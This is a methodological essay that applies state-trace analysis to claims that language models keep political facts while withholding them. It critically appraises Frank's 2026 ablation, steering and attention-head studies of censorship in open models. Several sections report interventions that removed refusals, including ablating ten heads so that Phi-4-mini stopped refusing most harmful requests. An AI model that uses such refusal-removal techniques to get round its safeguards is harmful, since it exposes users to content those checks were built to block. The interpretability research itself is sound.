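| Full strength | Full strength | 0.10 (2.8) | 0.20 (7.3) |
| Half strength | Half strength | 0.08 (2.4) | 0.35 (10.7) |
| No ablation | No ablation | 0.05 (1.7) | 0.45 (14.8) |
| Half strength | Full strength | 0.25 (7.4) | 0.05 (1.6) |

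Three reversals exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors on both measures. Comparing all nine pairs of an English and a Chinese point calls for a higher threshold of about 2.8, which two reversals still exceed. One barely does, but the reversal between the intact model in English and the half-ablated model in Chinese exceeds it easily, and one real reversal is enough to rule out a single rising curve.

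Results for questions about the same topic are correlated, however. If the 400 questions were split evenly across 20 topics, and results within a topic had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would be larger by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7. Only the first reversal in the table would still exceed 1.96, at 3.4. Asking the same questions in every condition would recover some of the lost precision, because an unusually easy topic would then raise both scores in a comparison.

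An easy recognition test would make the experiment uninformative. Suppose the experimenter used simpler questions that multiplied the odds of a right answer by 55 in every condition. The six recognition scores would keep the same order, but they would all be between 97.8% and 99.5%. In the comparison that had been the most convincing, the model would get about 398 of 400 right in English and 396 in Chinese, a difference of only one standard error. None of the five reversals would reach 1.96 standard errors on both measures. When recognition scores are almost tied, a rising curve can be nearly vertical, so it can fit almost any withholding scores. The experimenter would need about 2,300 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 98% from 99%, so making the test harder would be more practical.

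### Testing the whole plot

Comparing points two at a time is easy to follow but makes poor use of the data. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used a test that considers all the points together. The test finds the set of points on a rising curve that is closest to the data and measures how far the data are from it. It then simulates many experiments in which the true values lie on that curve and counts how often chance produces a misfit at least as large.

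In the two-language example, the closest rising curve needs three changes:

- The intact model in English and the half-ablated model in Chinese both get a recognition score of 0.71.
- The two fully ablated conditions both get a recognition score of 0.50.
- The half-ablated model in English and the fully ablated model in Chinese both get a withholding score of 0.275.

Squaring each change in standard errors and adding them up gives a misfit of about 42. If a single curve were correct, the average misfit would be at most 12, one for each of the 12 scores, and chance would produce 42 or more less than once in 10,000 experiments. (This again assumes independent questions.)

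Yeates and colleagues list several alternatives, including visual inspection, rank correlation, regression and Bayesian methods. Regression is simple, but it usually assumes straight lines, so a single bent curve can look like two lines. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* also lists conventional and Bayesian tests. A conventional test can reject a single curve but can't provide evidence for one. A Bayesian test can compare four possibilities: the ablation has no consistent effect, the groups of points don't overlap, one rising curve fits, or more than one parameter varies. This is useful because a plot without overlap also fits a single rising curve, and an experimenter shouldn't count it as support for one.

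Averaging over topics can make one underlying parameter look like two, and no test of the averages can correct this. Suppose that every topic follows the same rising curve of withholding against recognition, which passes through (0.30, 0.02), (0.65, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.90), with recognition given first. In English, all topics are at the middle point. In Chinese, half are at the lowest point and half at the highest, so their average is (0.60, 0.46). The English average therefore has higher recognition but lower withholding than the Chinese one, a reversal that occurs even though a single parameter explains every topic. This could easily happen if a model withheld answers on some topics in Chinese but not on others. Stephens and colleagues left out one earlier state-trace study partly because its only two-dimensional result had turned out to be an artefact of averaging over different groups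 of learners. Experimenters should therefore also plot topics separately, although the individual points will be noisier.

### What happened to published dissociations

In *Dimensions in data*, the psychologists Newell and Dunn (2008) argue that researchers should use state-trace analysis instead of dissociations to decide how many underlying variables a set of data requires, because it avoids the flaws of dissociations. Researchers often wrongly assume that an unobserved variable has a linear effect on every score. If the effect isn't linear, a manipulation can appear to affect one task more than another only because the two scores are on different parts of their curves.

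Stephens and colleagues tested how much this matters by reanalysing results that other psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning or two systems for learning categories. In one reasoning experiment, people judged whether arguments were valid. Under time pressure, they paid more attention to whether the conclusion was believable and less to whether it followed. On a state-trace plot, the four conditions fell very close to a single rising curve, although psychologists had taken the effect of time pressure as evidence for a fast, intuitive process and a slow, deliberate one.

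Only 6 of the 16 tests on reasoning were significant. Most of the papers had not reported how much scores varied between people, so Stephens and colleagues tried three plausible values, and the six tests were significant only with the lowest value.

The category-learning experiments compared two kinds of task. In a rule-based task, people can sort pictures with a simple rule, such as whether the stripes are wide. In an information-integration task, they have to combine two features, such as width and tilt, in a way that is hard to put into words. Of 63 datasets, 10 gave significant evidence against a single rising curve, compared with about 3 expected by chance if a single curve were always correct. Thirteen of the datasets came from manipulations that supposedly affected the two tasks differently, often in opposite ways, so they should have been the most likely to give such evidence. Only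 one did, from an experiment in which pressure to perform well helped people on the information-integration task and hurt them on the rule-based one.

These results are a good reason to distrust dissociations as a way of counting parameters, but weaker evidence that only one parameter was involved. Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments may have had too few conditions to reveal a second parameter, and that failing to reject a single curve doesn't prove that one process is responsible. They still suggest preferring a single process in such cases because it is simpler.

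Ashby (2019) objects in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied* that nothing can be inferred from a single curve, because a model with any number of parameters can produce one. He also rejects the appeal to simplicity, because statisticians normally judge simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, and a two-system model can have fewer than a one-system model.

Ashby also argues that the dissociations should count together even if none is decisive alone, just as 63 heads in a row would suggest a biased coin. Whether this works depends on how much more probable each result is with two systems than with one. If each is 1.1 times as probable, 63 independent results multiply the odds by about 400, but if each is equally probable either way, the odds stay the same however many there are. The datasets were also not fully independent, because they came from only 28 papers and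 some of them shared conditions. With 28 independent results, the same ratio of 1.1 would multiply the odds by only about 14. Ashby's case is stronger where the two-system theory predicted a dissociation in advance and its rival made no prediction, as happened with the effect of delaying feedback.

### What a rising curve rules out

Ashby and Bamber prove that a set of results fits a single rising curve if and only if it contains no double dissociation. By this they mean the pattern Davies calls DD2, where one condition scores higher on the first task and another scores higher on the second. Stephens and colleagues wrote that many dissociations "disappear" under state-trace analysis, but the proof shows that this is the wrong description of most of them.

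The proof uses the sum of the two scores in each condition. If there is no double dissociation, a condition with a higher total can't have a lower score on either task, so neither score falls as the total rises. The total can then serve as the single parameter. If two conditions show a double dissociation, no rising curve can pass through both of their points.

A single dissociation and the five-step argument are both compatible with a rising curve, so finding such a curve doesn't refute either. If an intact model recognises 90% of the answers and withholds 80%, and an ablated one still recognises 90% but withholds 5%, the two points lie on a vertical line. The difference in withholding is real, but a state-trace plot of these two points can't show whether one parameter changed or two.

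### Curves that rise and fall

The tests above assume that neither score ever falls as the parameter rises. Ashby and Bamber argue that state-trace analysis doesn't need this assumption and is much less useful with it. Their example is a widely used model of category learning in which people divide their attention between two features. Performance on the rule-based task keeps improving as attention to the relevant feature rises to 100%, but performance on the information-integration task is best at 50% and then declines. The single parameter therefore traces a curve that rises and then falls, and a test that allows only rising curves would wrongly count two parameters.

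Stephens and colleagues had suggested that such an attention parameter could often explain the single rising curves they found. But Ashby and Bamber show that it could do so only if everyone in those experiments was on the same side of the peak.

The same problem could arise with withholding, because severe damage can increase refusals instead of reducing them. The curve would then turn back up as recognition falls, even though the amount of damage is a single parameter.

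Supporters of the assumption can reply that it is much milder than assuming straight lines, and that experimenters can often choose measures that satisfy it. But *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* acknowledges that when points don't fit a rising curve, either there may be two underlying variables or the assumption may be wrong.

Without the assumption, the experiment needs more measurements, because some bending curve will pass through any six points. In the two-language example, a curve could go up through the Chinese points, turn, and come back down through the English ones. To rule this out, the experimenter could mix the languages in different proportions and ablate the model at several strengths for each mixture. The new points will fall on the curve connecting the two groups if one parameter is responsible, and will probably fill the area between the groups if two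 parameters vary.

### Parameters and systems

Even a clear count of two parameters does not determine the number of systems. In the cannon example, one person might say that the ball's flight is a single process because Newton's laws explain all of it. Another might count two processes, one that sets the speed and one that sets the direction. A third might also count two, the vertical motion and the horizontal motion. Ashby and Bamber consider all three views reasonable. The three agree on the equations and the number of parameters, and disagree only about what to call a process.

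Ashby and Bamber define two tasks as depending on a single system if any small change to a parameter that alters performance on one task also alters performance on the other. With several systems, some parameter can affect one system without affecting another. They prove that, except for plots containing horizontal or vertical segments, any plot that a single-system model can produce is also possible with a multiple-system model, and vice versa.

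Half of the proof takes only a few lines. For any recognition score x and withholding score y, define two parameters:

θ₁ = x + y

θ₂ = x − y

The scores are then (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 and (θ₁ − θ₂)/2, so changing either parameter alone changes both scores. This is a single system by the definition, and it can reproduce any set of points. In the two-language example, the intact model in English has θ₁ = 1.20 and θ₂ = 0.40, while the half-ablated model in Chinese has θ₁ = 1.22 and θ₂ = 0.02. These parameters have no obvious meaning, and Ashby and Bamber acknowledge that the proof doesn't make such a model plausible. But they show that two established theories of category learning, one with a single system and one with two, can each produce every kind of plot.

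A more plausible single mechanism could also explain the two-language scores. Suppose that ablation weakens the model's signal that a question is sensitive, that this signal is slightly weaker in Chinese, and that the model refuses at a much lower signal strength in Chinese. The points then don't fit one curve, because signal strength and the refusal threshold are two parameters, but recognition and withholding could still depend on the same signal. As noted earlier, a DD2 pattern rules out damage to one shared resource only if both conditions have the same performance/resource curves, and changing the language may change those curves. Testing two ablations on the same questions reduces this risk.

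Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, gives a simple example of one mechanism with two parameters. Let a detector's signal be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and let the model refuse whenever the signal exceeds a threshold.

| Detector | Refuses sensitive questions | Refuses harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average signals 2 apart, threshold at 1 | 84% | 16% |
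| Same detector, threshold raised to 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Average signals 1 apart, threshold at 1 | 50% | 16% |

Raising the threshold moves the model along one curve of hits against false alarms, while weakening the detector moves it to another curve. The two altered models can differ in opposite directions on the two measures, depending on which direction counts as better on each, even though each model has only one detector. Plotting hits against false alarms is a standard way to assess classifiers, and it could also help show whether an ablation made a model worse at detecting sensitive questions or only less inclined to refuse them. The state-trace plot generalises this plot.

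The leading supporters of state-trace analysis accept much of this. As Ashby reports, John Dunn and colleagues conceded in 2014 that counting systems "is an impossible task for any statistical procedure or inferential logic", because psychologists have no adequate definition of a system. They also accept that several variables can produce a single curve if they change together. They still think the number of variables is useful evidence about mechanisms, provided researchers weigh it alongside other evidence. The two sides now disagree mostly about how strong the evidence from a single curve is, and whether psychologists should prefer a single-process explanation when the data are inconclusive.

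Because of the exception for horizontal and vertical lines, a single system in Ashby and Bamber's sense can't explain the result if disabling a component changes withholding and has exactly no effect on recognition. This is an idealised version of the single dissociation in the five-step argument. But no experiment can establish that an effect is exactly zero, and an experimenter would also see a vertical line if recognition were stuck near 100%.

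Data that depend on two variables can also fall on a single curve. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of how Chinese people recognise faces, describes a way to look for a second variable by plotting the same data on different axes. With a language model, the experimenter could plot withholding in English against withholding in Chinese, using several ablation strengths and wordings. If the data depend on only one variable, the points should form a single curve on these axes too. If they don't, the original pair of measures probably responded to the same combination of variables, as the cannonball's height and flight time do.

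### Two curves from one small network

Yeates and colleagues tried the method on artificial networks whose internal structure they knew exactly. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences of Xs and Ys arranged in groups of three. The third symbol in each group was the same as the first under one rule and the opposite under the other. They used two learning rates, 0.15 and 0.40, which control how much a network's weights change after each error. They plotted how well the networks had learned one rule against how well they had learned the other at seven stages of training.

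Yeates and colleagues mainly used a simple recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in as part of its next input. Most psychologists would call this a single system, so they expected one curve, but they found two. With the higher learning rate, networks learned the "same" rule better relative to the "opposite" one. Adding the learning rate to a regression raised the share of variation it explained from 94.6% to 98.1%. They then removed the feedback and left only one layer of trainable weights. In this simpler network, all the points fell close to one line, which explained 99.4% of the variation.

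The amount of training varied as well as the learning rate, which makes the result less paradoxical. In the simpler network, learning faster seems to have had the same effect as training for longer, so the two acted as one parameter. In the recurrent network, two layers of weights changed together and influenced each other, so a higher learning rate also changed what the network learned best. This fits the mathematics of Ashby and Bamber. Yeates and colleagues conclude that a single system can contain several processes, and that state-trace analysis can detect much finer differences than they had expected.

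A language model has dozens of layers, and an intervention can alter several quantities at once in many ways. Two curves should therefore be common in ablation experiments, so they are only modest evidence for separate mechanisms. A single curve would be more surprising if it held across many ablation strengths, languages and wordings, with recognition well below 100% and enough questions to detect small reversals. It would suggest that the ablation had not separated knowing from withholding, although other ablations still might.

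### What is easier with models than with patients

An experimenter can ablate a language model at ten strengths, restore it exactly each time, and repeat the whole series on an identical copy. Every point then comes from the same model, which satisfies an assumption that Ashby and Bamber emphasise, that the two scores in each condition belong together. Neuropsychologists can't increase a patient's lesion in steps, so they have to compare patients who have different injuries and had different abilities beforehand. A curve drawn through those patients' scores mixes the effects of damage with differences between people.

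The experimenter can also choose new conditions in response to earlier results. Ashby and Bamber mention adaptive methods that search for pairs of conditions that fall in the wrong order. With a language model, such a search might test thousands of combinations of strength and wording. Some pairs would show a reversal by chance, so the experimenter would have to repeat the clearest reversals with new questions.

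A censored topic may not have enough suitable facts for 400 questions, though. Rewording a question about the same fact doesn't make an independent one, and running a model a hundred times on one question about Tiananmen gives a precise refusal rate for that question but little information about others.

Ablation strength may not be a single parameter either, because an α above 1 reverses a signal instead of removing it. If the points leave the curve only at strengths above 1, the intervention may have added the second parameter. Other components could also change the shape of a curve by compensating for the ablation.

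Finally, two components can vary independently even when knowing and withholding both use them. In the earlier example of two shared modules, partially damaging each module at several strengths would produce two curves. These would correctly indicate two parameters, even though neither ability had its own module.

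## Appraising a published claim: political censorship in open models

Frank's March 2026 study of political censorship applies the five-step argument to real models and reports enough numbers for a reader to check it. It concludes that post-training mostly leaves a model's knowledge alone and adds a separate policy for expressing it.

The study covers nine open-weight models from Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, OpenBMB and Microsoft, whose Phi-4-mini is the Western comparison. Some tests also include Yi-1.5-9B. Frank trained probes to distinguish politically sensitive prompts from harmless ones, ablated the political direction in four models, and compared the models' answers in English and Chinese.

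The probes have good controls. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts means little, as explained earlier, and even probes that distinguish food from technology achieved it. Frank therefore relied on the test with a held-out topic, where accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 100%. The tested models represent political sensitivity in a way that carries over between topics.

But this evidence of detection doesn't establish the conclusion about knowledge, because a model can detect that a question about Tiananmen is sensitive without having information about what happened there. Evidence that the models retained the facts has to come from their answers.

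### Two more accurate answers

Frank reports that ablation removed censorship in all four models and produced accurate answers in three of them: GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini. Human raters classified 32 answers in each condition, and two raters agreed closely about which were accurate. Converted from percentages to counts, the pooled results are:

| Condition | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Made up |
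|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Political direction ablated | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety direction ablated | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Ablating the political direction produced two more accurate answers and two fewer evasive ones. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 31. Detecting a true change from 46.9% to 53.1% with 80% probability would take about 1,000 answers per condition.

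Ablating the safety direction gave 25 answers that were at least partly factual, compared with 24 for the political direction and 20 for the intact models. These differences are also within the range of chance, and they give no reason to think that ablating the political direction had a special effect on what the models disclosed.

The panel is better evidence that knowledge survived. The number of answers with some correct content rose from 20 to 24, and a true loss of more than about ten percentage points would be surprising. None of the 32 answers described the wrong event. However, the intact models were already answering most of the questions, so this mainly shows that the ablation did little harm. To show that it released withheld knowledge, Frank would have to report how many of the six questions that the intact models evaded were answered correctly after ablation. The totals can't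 show this, because a model might have started answering one question and stopped answering another.

### Few refusals to remove

In a separate set of tests, Frank counted refusals in the four models above and Qwen2.5-7B, comparing the political direction with the three control directions at six layers each. Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in all five models.

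| Model | Refusals before ablation | Largest change from any control direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 48 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 of 48 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 48 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 of 48 | 2 |

Only Qwen3-8B refused often enough for the comparison to be convincing. In Phi-4-mini, the sentiment direction raised refusals from three to seven at one layer, a bigger change than removing all three would have been. Frank attributes this to a single prompt, but four responses changed. In DeepSeek-R1, a control direction changed as many responses as there were refusals to remove.

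The result for GLM-4-9B is borderline. If ablation had no real effect and each changed response were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16.

These models were poor subjects for the experiment because they rarely refused, which left little withholding for an ablation to remove.

### Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen

Qwen3-8B refused more, and ablation did end its refusals. But it then answered questions about Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and questions about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of permitted criticism in Mao's China, with Waterloo. Frank classified 96 responses from tests at several strengths:

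| Response | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

(The column for the safety direction comes from 48 responses.)

Frank writes that 72% of the responses contained a wrong event or a wrong date, but those two rows add up to only 59%. The percentages imply that 37 responses named a wrong event, 19 gave a wrong date and 13 were generic filler. That makes 69 of 96, or 72%, so the reported figure seems to include the filler. Filler that loses the topic is a failure, but it doesn't substitute one event for another. Another 19% of the responses were incoherent, so the total share of damaged responses was higher than 72%.

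One response in 96 was accurate. This is the opposite of the result in the other three models, where knowledge survived but withholding barely changed. The five-step argument requires withholding to stop and knowledge to survive in the same model. Frank's ablation results don't clearly show both in any of the four.

Frank deserves credit for reading the answers, because counting refusals would have made Qwen3-8B look like the best result in the study. Frank recommends as a general rule that once researchers have shown that an intervention changes a model's behaviour, they should examine how the model fails.

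### Why Qwen3-8B may have changed the subject

In Frank's explanation, Qwen3-8B stores political sensitivity and facts about the topic along the same direction, so removing one removes the other, while the other models store them separately. If this is right, Qwen3-8B is a counterexample to the claim that knowing and withholding are separate, and whether they are separate depends on the model.

Alternatively, the ablation may have stopped Qwen3-8B from identifying the topic but left its facts about Tiananmen intact. If the model can't identify the event in a question, nothing would trigger a refusal, and it may well describe some other event. Both refusals and correct answers would then disappear. An experimenter could check this by asking the ablated model which country the question concerns, or by giving it a multiple-choice question with the necessary context in the options.

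The strength of the intervention makes this more plausible. These experiments used α between 2 and 20, which makes them steering rather than ablation. They all reversed the signal, and the highest strength also made it 19 times as large.

How the reversed signal affects later layers depends on the harmless prompts that helped define the direction. Frank's follow-up paper describes such prompts as parallels on non-Chinese topics, such as a question about the Berlin Wall paired with one about Tiananmen Square. The direction therefore separates Chinese events from foreign ones as well as sensitive questions from harmless ones. Reversing it could push the model towards a famous event outside China, such as Pearl Harbor or Waterloo.

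The follow-up also provides some direct evidence that Qwen3-8B still had the facts. Frank subtracted a fixed amount of a similar direction from the activations at one layer, then repeated the test with larger amounts. On eight Tiananmen prompts, refusals fell from 100% to zero, and at high strengths the model gave direct historical answers. This was also steering, and language models labeled the answers "factual" without human raters checking the labels. Even so, if a different intervention on the same model can produce historical answers, the March result is weak evidence that the facts and the policy are inseparable. The retraining experiment described earlier, in which a Qwen3 model began to state far more of the censored facts, supports the same conclusion.

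The most useful next test would set α to 1, or replace the reading with its average over both kinds of prompt. If the wrong events disappeared, the reversal probably caused them. If they remained, Frank's explanation would be more plausible.

### A replication that could not fail

Frank used some of the same prompts to choose the strength of the original ablation and to test it, and so ran a replication with separate prompts. At each of six layers, Frank chose the strength using two Tiananmen prompts and tested the result on two others. Frank also tested it on eight prompts from a broader set.

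Refusals were absent or almost absent at every layer, and Frank considers the problem resolved. But the intact model also answered both of the Tiananmen prompts and all eight of the broader ones, so the ablation had no refusals to remove. At two layers, the ablated model refused one of the eight. The replication shows that the intervention seldom causes new refusals, but it can't show whether the intervention stops existing ones. The concern about choosing and testing on the same prompts also remains.

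### Results that depend on the prompts

The political direction that worked well on Qwen3-8B came from prompts on a single topic, Tiananmen. Ablating it reduced refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero. When Frank computed a direction from eight topics, ablating it reduced refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4% of the 72 prompts, which removed roughly four of 17 refusals. The largest change from ablating a control direction was two refusals. So the claim that political ablation eliminated refusals in Qwen3-8B holds for the Tiananmen direction but not for the eight-topic one.

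Frank suggests that the broad direction dilutes the effect on each topic. That may be true, but a wider range of political prompts should make a general policy of withholding political answers easier to find. The narrow direction could instead represent the topic itself, which would also explain why reversing it made the model talk about other events.

The follow-up supports this concern. Of 120 English prompts on 15 political subjects, Qwen3-8B refused all eight about Tiananmen, one about Falun Gong and none of the rest. With refusals so concentrated, the Tiananmen prompts can't show whether a direction represents "refuse this" or "this is about Tiananmen". A better test would keep the topic the same by comparing Tiananmen questions that the model refuses with ones it answers.

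GLM-4-9B has a related problem. The cosine of 0.93 between its political and safety directions, mentioned earlier, came from narrow political prompts. With broader prompts, the cosine was only 0.16, and its confidence interval included zero. Whether the model appears to reuse its safety machinery for political censorship therefore depends on which prompts are used.

The results of a survey of 46 models were just as unstable. With eight prompts, Baidu's ERNIE appeared to refuse questions about China 50 percentage points less often than matched questions about the West, but with 32 prompts it refused them 74 points more often. The difference for MiniMax's model fell from 61 points to zero. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four had a difference above 20 points in the 32-prompt test.

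Frank reports these reversals and advises readers to treat results from small sets of prompts as hypotheses. The same caution applies to the ablation panel, because it has only 32 answers per condition, or about ten per model.

### The same question in Chinese

The comparison between languages is stronger evidence that models withhold things they know. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions in English but refused three or four of the 16 in Chinese (the paper gives both figures). If language made no difference, the chance that all the refusals would be in Chinese would be about 3% with three refusals and 1% with four.

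Refusals were only part of the change. A language model rated how closely each Chinese answer followed the Chinese government's account, from 1 for neutral to 5 for fully slanted. GLM-Z1's answers averaged 3.75. On matched questions about Western events, every model scored about 1, so the slant depends on the subject and doesn't come from using Chinese alone.

A higher refusal rate in Chinese is not enough to identify censorship. Phi-4-mini also refused three or four of the 16 Chinese questions and none of the English ones, although Microsoft presumably had no wish to enforce Chinese censorship. Frank found that it refused only provocative wording, such as a statement that Xi Jinping is a dictator, while the Chinese models also refused plain factual questions. This difference is a sensible way to distinguish political censorship from general caution.

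For GLM-Z1, the evidence supports half of the claim that knowing and withholding vary independently. The model has the facts in English, and withholding increases in Chinese. It remains unclear whether the model can reach the same facts from a Chinese prompt. A multiple-choice test in Chinese would help settle this and supply the recognition scores needed for a state-trace plot.

That test is less necessary for GLM-4-9B. Human raters judged 88% of its Chinese answers accurate and none of them propaganda, so it can evidently retrieve many of the facts in Chinese. Comparing it with GLM-Z1, which comes from the same company and gives much more slanted answers, would be informative.

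### Does Yi withhold nothing?

Yi-1.5-9B, Frank's example of detection without censorship, refused 6.2% of the Chinese questions and none of the English ones. But Frank judged Yi only by its refusals and did not include it in the ratings of slanted answers. By the same standard, Qwen3.5-4B would also count as uncensored, since it refused nothing, yet its Chinese answers received the highest possible score for slant. Yi may be as neutral as Frank believes, but someone would have to read its answers to confirm that.

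### Slanted answers as withholding

The four Qwen models illustrate why a count of refusals can be so misleading:

| Model | Released | Refusals in Chinese | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Suppose the last two rows described an ablated Qwen3-8B. Refusals would have fallen from 25% to zero, but the answers would have become slightly more slanted. A researcher who counted only refusals would miss the added slant and report that the ablation had stopped the withholding completely.

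The exact scores deserve some scepticism because they came from Google's Gemini, which found political evasion in the ablated answers far more often than the human rater did. Of the 43 answers that Gemini labelled evasive, the human rater agreed on 14. Frank therefore treats the scores as a ranking. No human has checked the perfect 5s, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short official statements that Gemini rated as close to refusals.

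Human ratings confirm the broad pattern for two of the models. In Chinese, raters classified 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 78% of DeepSeek-R1's as propaganda, and almost none as accurate. Two raters agreed well on propaganda but much less on evasion. The sample is smaller than it looks, because each model's 32 answers apparently came from 16 questions, each asked twice. Of the 128 rated answers, 58 were classified as propaganda, and Frank reports 29 of these without ablation and 29 with a control direction ablated.

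A slanted answer counts as withholding only if the model knows what it leaves out or contradicts. A model trained mainly on official accounts might give the official version because it learned no other. An experimenter could use a multiple-choice test to find out which facts the model knows, then count how many appear in its open-ended answers. If the model recognises ten relevant facts about Tiananmen and states three, it has withheld seven, whether it refused, changed the subject or wrote a long answer about social stability.

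Propaganda would also have been a better target for the ablation than refusal. DeepSeek-R1 refused only two of the 48 questions in the tests with control directions, but most of its Chinese answers were propaganda. If ablating the political direction made those answers accurate and ablating control directions left them unchanged, the experiment would show a large effect.

### From a direction to an attention head

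In the follow-up, which first appeared in April 2026, Frank looked for the components that turn detection into refusal. The full analysis covers Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. Frank also screened nine other models for similar components, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each analysis used 120 pairs of prompts, five times as many as the 24 pairs behind the March directions. The prompts for Qwen3-8B were political, while those for Phi-4-mini and Gemma were harmful requests.

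The main tool is an interchange test. Frank runs the model on a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one, stores a head's output from each, and then swaps them. Let L be the model's average surprise (the negative log-probability per token) at the continuation that belongs to the harmless prompt. Two quantities follow:

necessity = L(sensitive prompt) − L(sensitive prompt with the head's harmless output)

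sufficiency = L(harmless prompt with the head's sensitive output) − L(harmless prompt)

Dividing each by the ordinary difference in L between the two prompts gives a percentage. For example, if L is 3 on the sensitive prompt and 1 on the harmless one, and a swap reduces L on the sensitive prompt to 2.978, the necessity is 0.022 / 2, or 1.1%.

This is a better intervention than reversing a direction at a strength of 20, because Frank inserts only values that the head produces on real prompts. The sufficiency test also resembles the transfer test recommended earlier, but it measures a change in probability, not whether the model refuses.

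In Qwen3-8B, one head in layer 17 scored highest on the two measures combined. Frank calls it a gate. It attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and mostly to punctuation in matched harmless ones. Several heads in layers 22 and 23, which Frank calls amplifiers, then strengthen the signal towards refusal.

The gate's effect is almost certainly real but small. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times, and no random version matched the observed score, even when the comparison used the best of all ten heads tested. But the gate's necessity was only 1.1% and its sufficiency 0.3%, so swapping its output left nearly 99% of the difference between the prompts. The interchange test covered only ten of the model's 1,152 heads, selected by earlier screens, so it could have missed a more important one.

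To find out whether the gate influences the amplifiers, Frank set its output to zero. The contributions of five of six later heads fell by 5 to 26%, and the sixth head's rose. Suppression averaged 10.5%. When Frank disabled ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time, the average was 3.9%, and the most disruptive head caused 7.7%. Zeroing an output can itself introduce a false signal, as the earlier comparison of substitutes showed, but Frank zeroed the random heads too. This is fairly good evidence that the gate feeds into the amplifiers.

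Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. Feed-forward blocks contributed about 23% of the direct signal towards refusal across the 120 pairs, but about 61% on prompts concentrated on one topic. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's refusals in English concern Tiananmen, so the feed-forward blocks may matter a good deal for the behaviour that the gate is supposed to explain.

### Whether the gate controls refusals

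The abstract of the follow-up on the website of the ICML conference calls the gate "causally necessary" (Frank's phrase). That is defensible for the internal signal. For the model's behaviour, the human ratings in the current version of the paper give a different picture. Raters who did not know the conditions classified Phi-4-mini's responses to harmful requests:

| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
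|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Gate head alone | 32 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |

Disabling the gate made almost no difference, but intervening on ten heads together ended most refusals. The model therefore has enough redundancy to refuse without its gate. In Gemma 2 2B, even intervening on whole bands of heads only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to an automated count.

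An internal signal was also a poor guide to individual responses. Across 96 responses in Phi-4-mini, the change in the signal had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal, but this fell to about zero once Frank removed the average differences between interventions. The test was weak because most interventions produced nearly uniform results. Still, it gives no support for using the signal to predict whether the model will refuse a given prompt.

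The best evidence that a gate can trigger refusals comes from requests that Frank rewrote in a code. Phi-4-mini treated them as puzzles and refused none of the 120. When Frank inserted the gate's output from the uncoded version of each request, an automated count found 58 refusals. Restoring one head's output was therefore often enough to bring refusal back, although removing it was not enough to stop the model from refusing an ordinary request. The same procedure restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but that model had refused only nine of the uncoded prompts by the same count, so there were few to restore.

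This result also bears on the two chains described earlier, in which a detector reads either the question or the retrieved answer. The gate acts about halfway through Qwen3-8B and a third of the way through Phi-4-mini, and it seems to depend on how the question is written. That fits a detector that reads the question. But a coded question could also prevent the model from retrieving the facts, so the detector may still read the retrieved answer.

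The screens of the nine other models found candidate heads with necessities between 1.0% and 4.7%. Frank selected the highest-scoring candidate in each model, which tends to produce a positive score even when no candidate matters much. He also did not test whether these heads change the models' answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best candidate's sufficiency was slightly negative, so it does not qualify as a trigger. The screens suggest where to look in larger models but don't yet establish that those models have gates.

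The follow-up's main contribution to the question of separate mechanisms is to identify ten heads that refusal depends on, at least in Phi-4-mini. It doesn't test whether the model's knowledge also depends on them. An experimenter could now check this by disabling the heads and giving the model a demanding recall test on both harmless and sensitive subjects. Until someone does, we can't rule out that the heads serve both knowing and refusing.

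### Verdicts on the models

The table applies three of the four claims about separateness to the models in the two papers. It leaves out the claim that knowing and withholding have different directions, because neither paper's cosines test it. The available cosines compare the direction for political sensitivity with the one for safety refusal, and neither with a direction for the facts that a model withholds.

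| Model | Different directions | Independent variation | Distinct components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Political and safety directions differ, but facts untested | Half supported, mainly by the follow-up's historical answers | Not shown. The gate's effect is small and its role in knowing is untested |
| GLM-4-9B | Depends on the prompts, and facts untested | Weak evidence for half, from five refusals | Untested |
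| DeepSeek-R1 | As for Qwen3-8B | Not shown. Too few refusals, and slanted answers are the better target | Untested |
| Phi-4-mini | As for Qwen3-8B | Not shown. Interventions can stop refusals, but nobody measured knowledge separately | Half supported. Refusal depends on a group of heads that knowing may also need |
| GLM-Z1 | Untested | Half supported, by the change of language | A candidate head, with no test of behaviour |
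| Yi-1.5-9B | As for Qwen3-8B | Not shown. Its answers need rating for slant | Untested |
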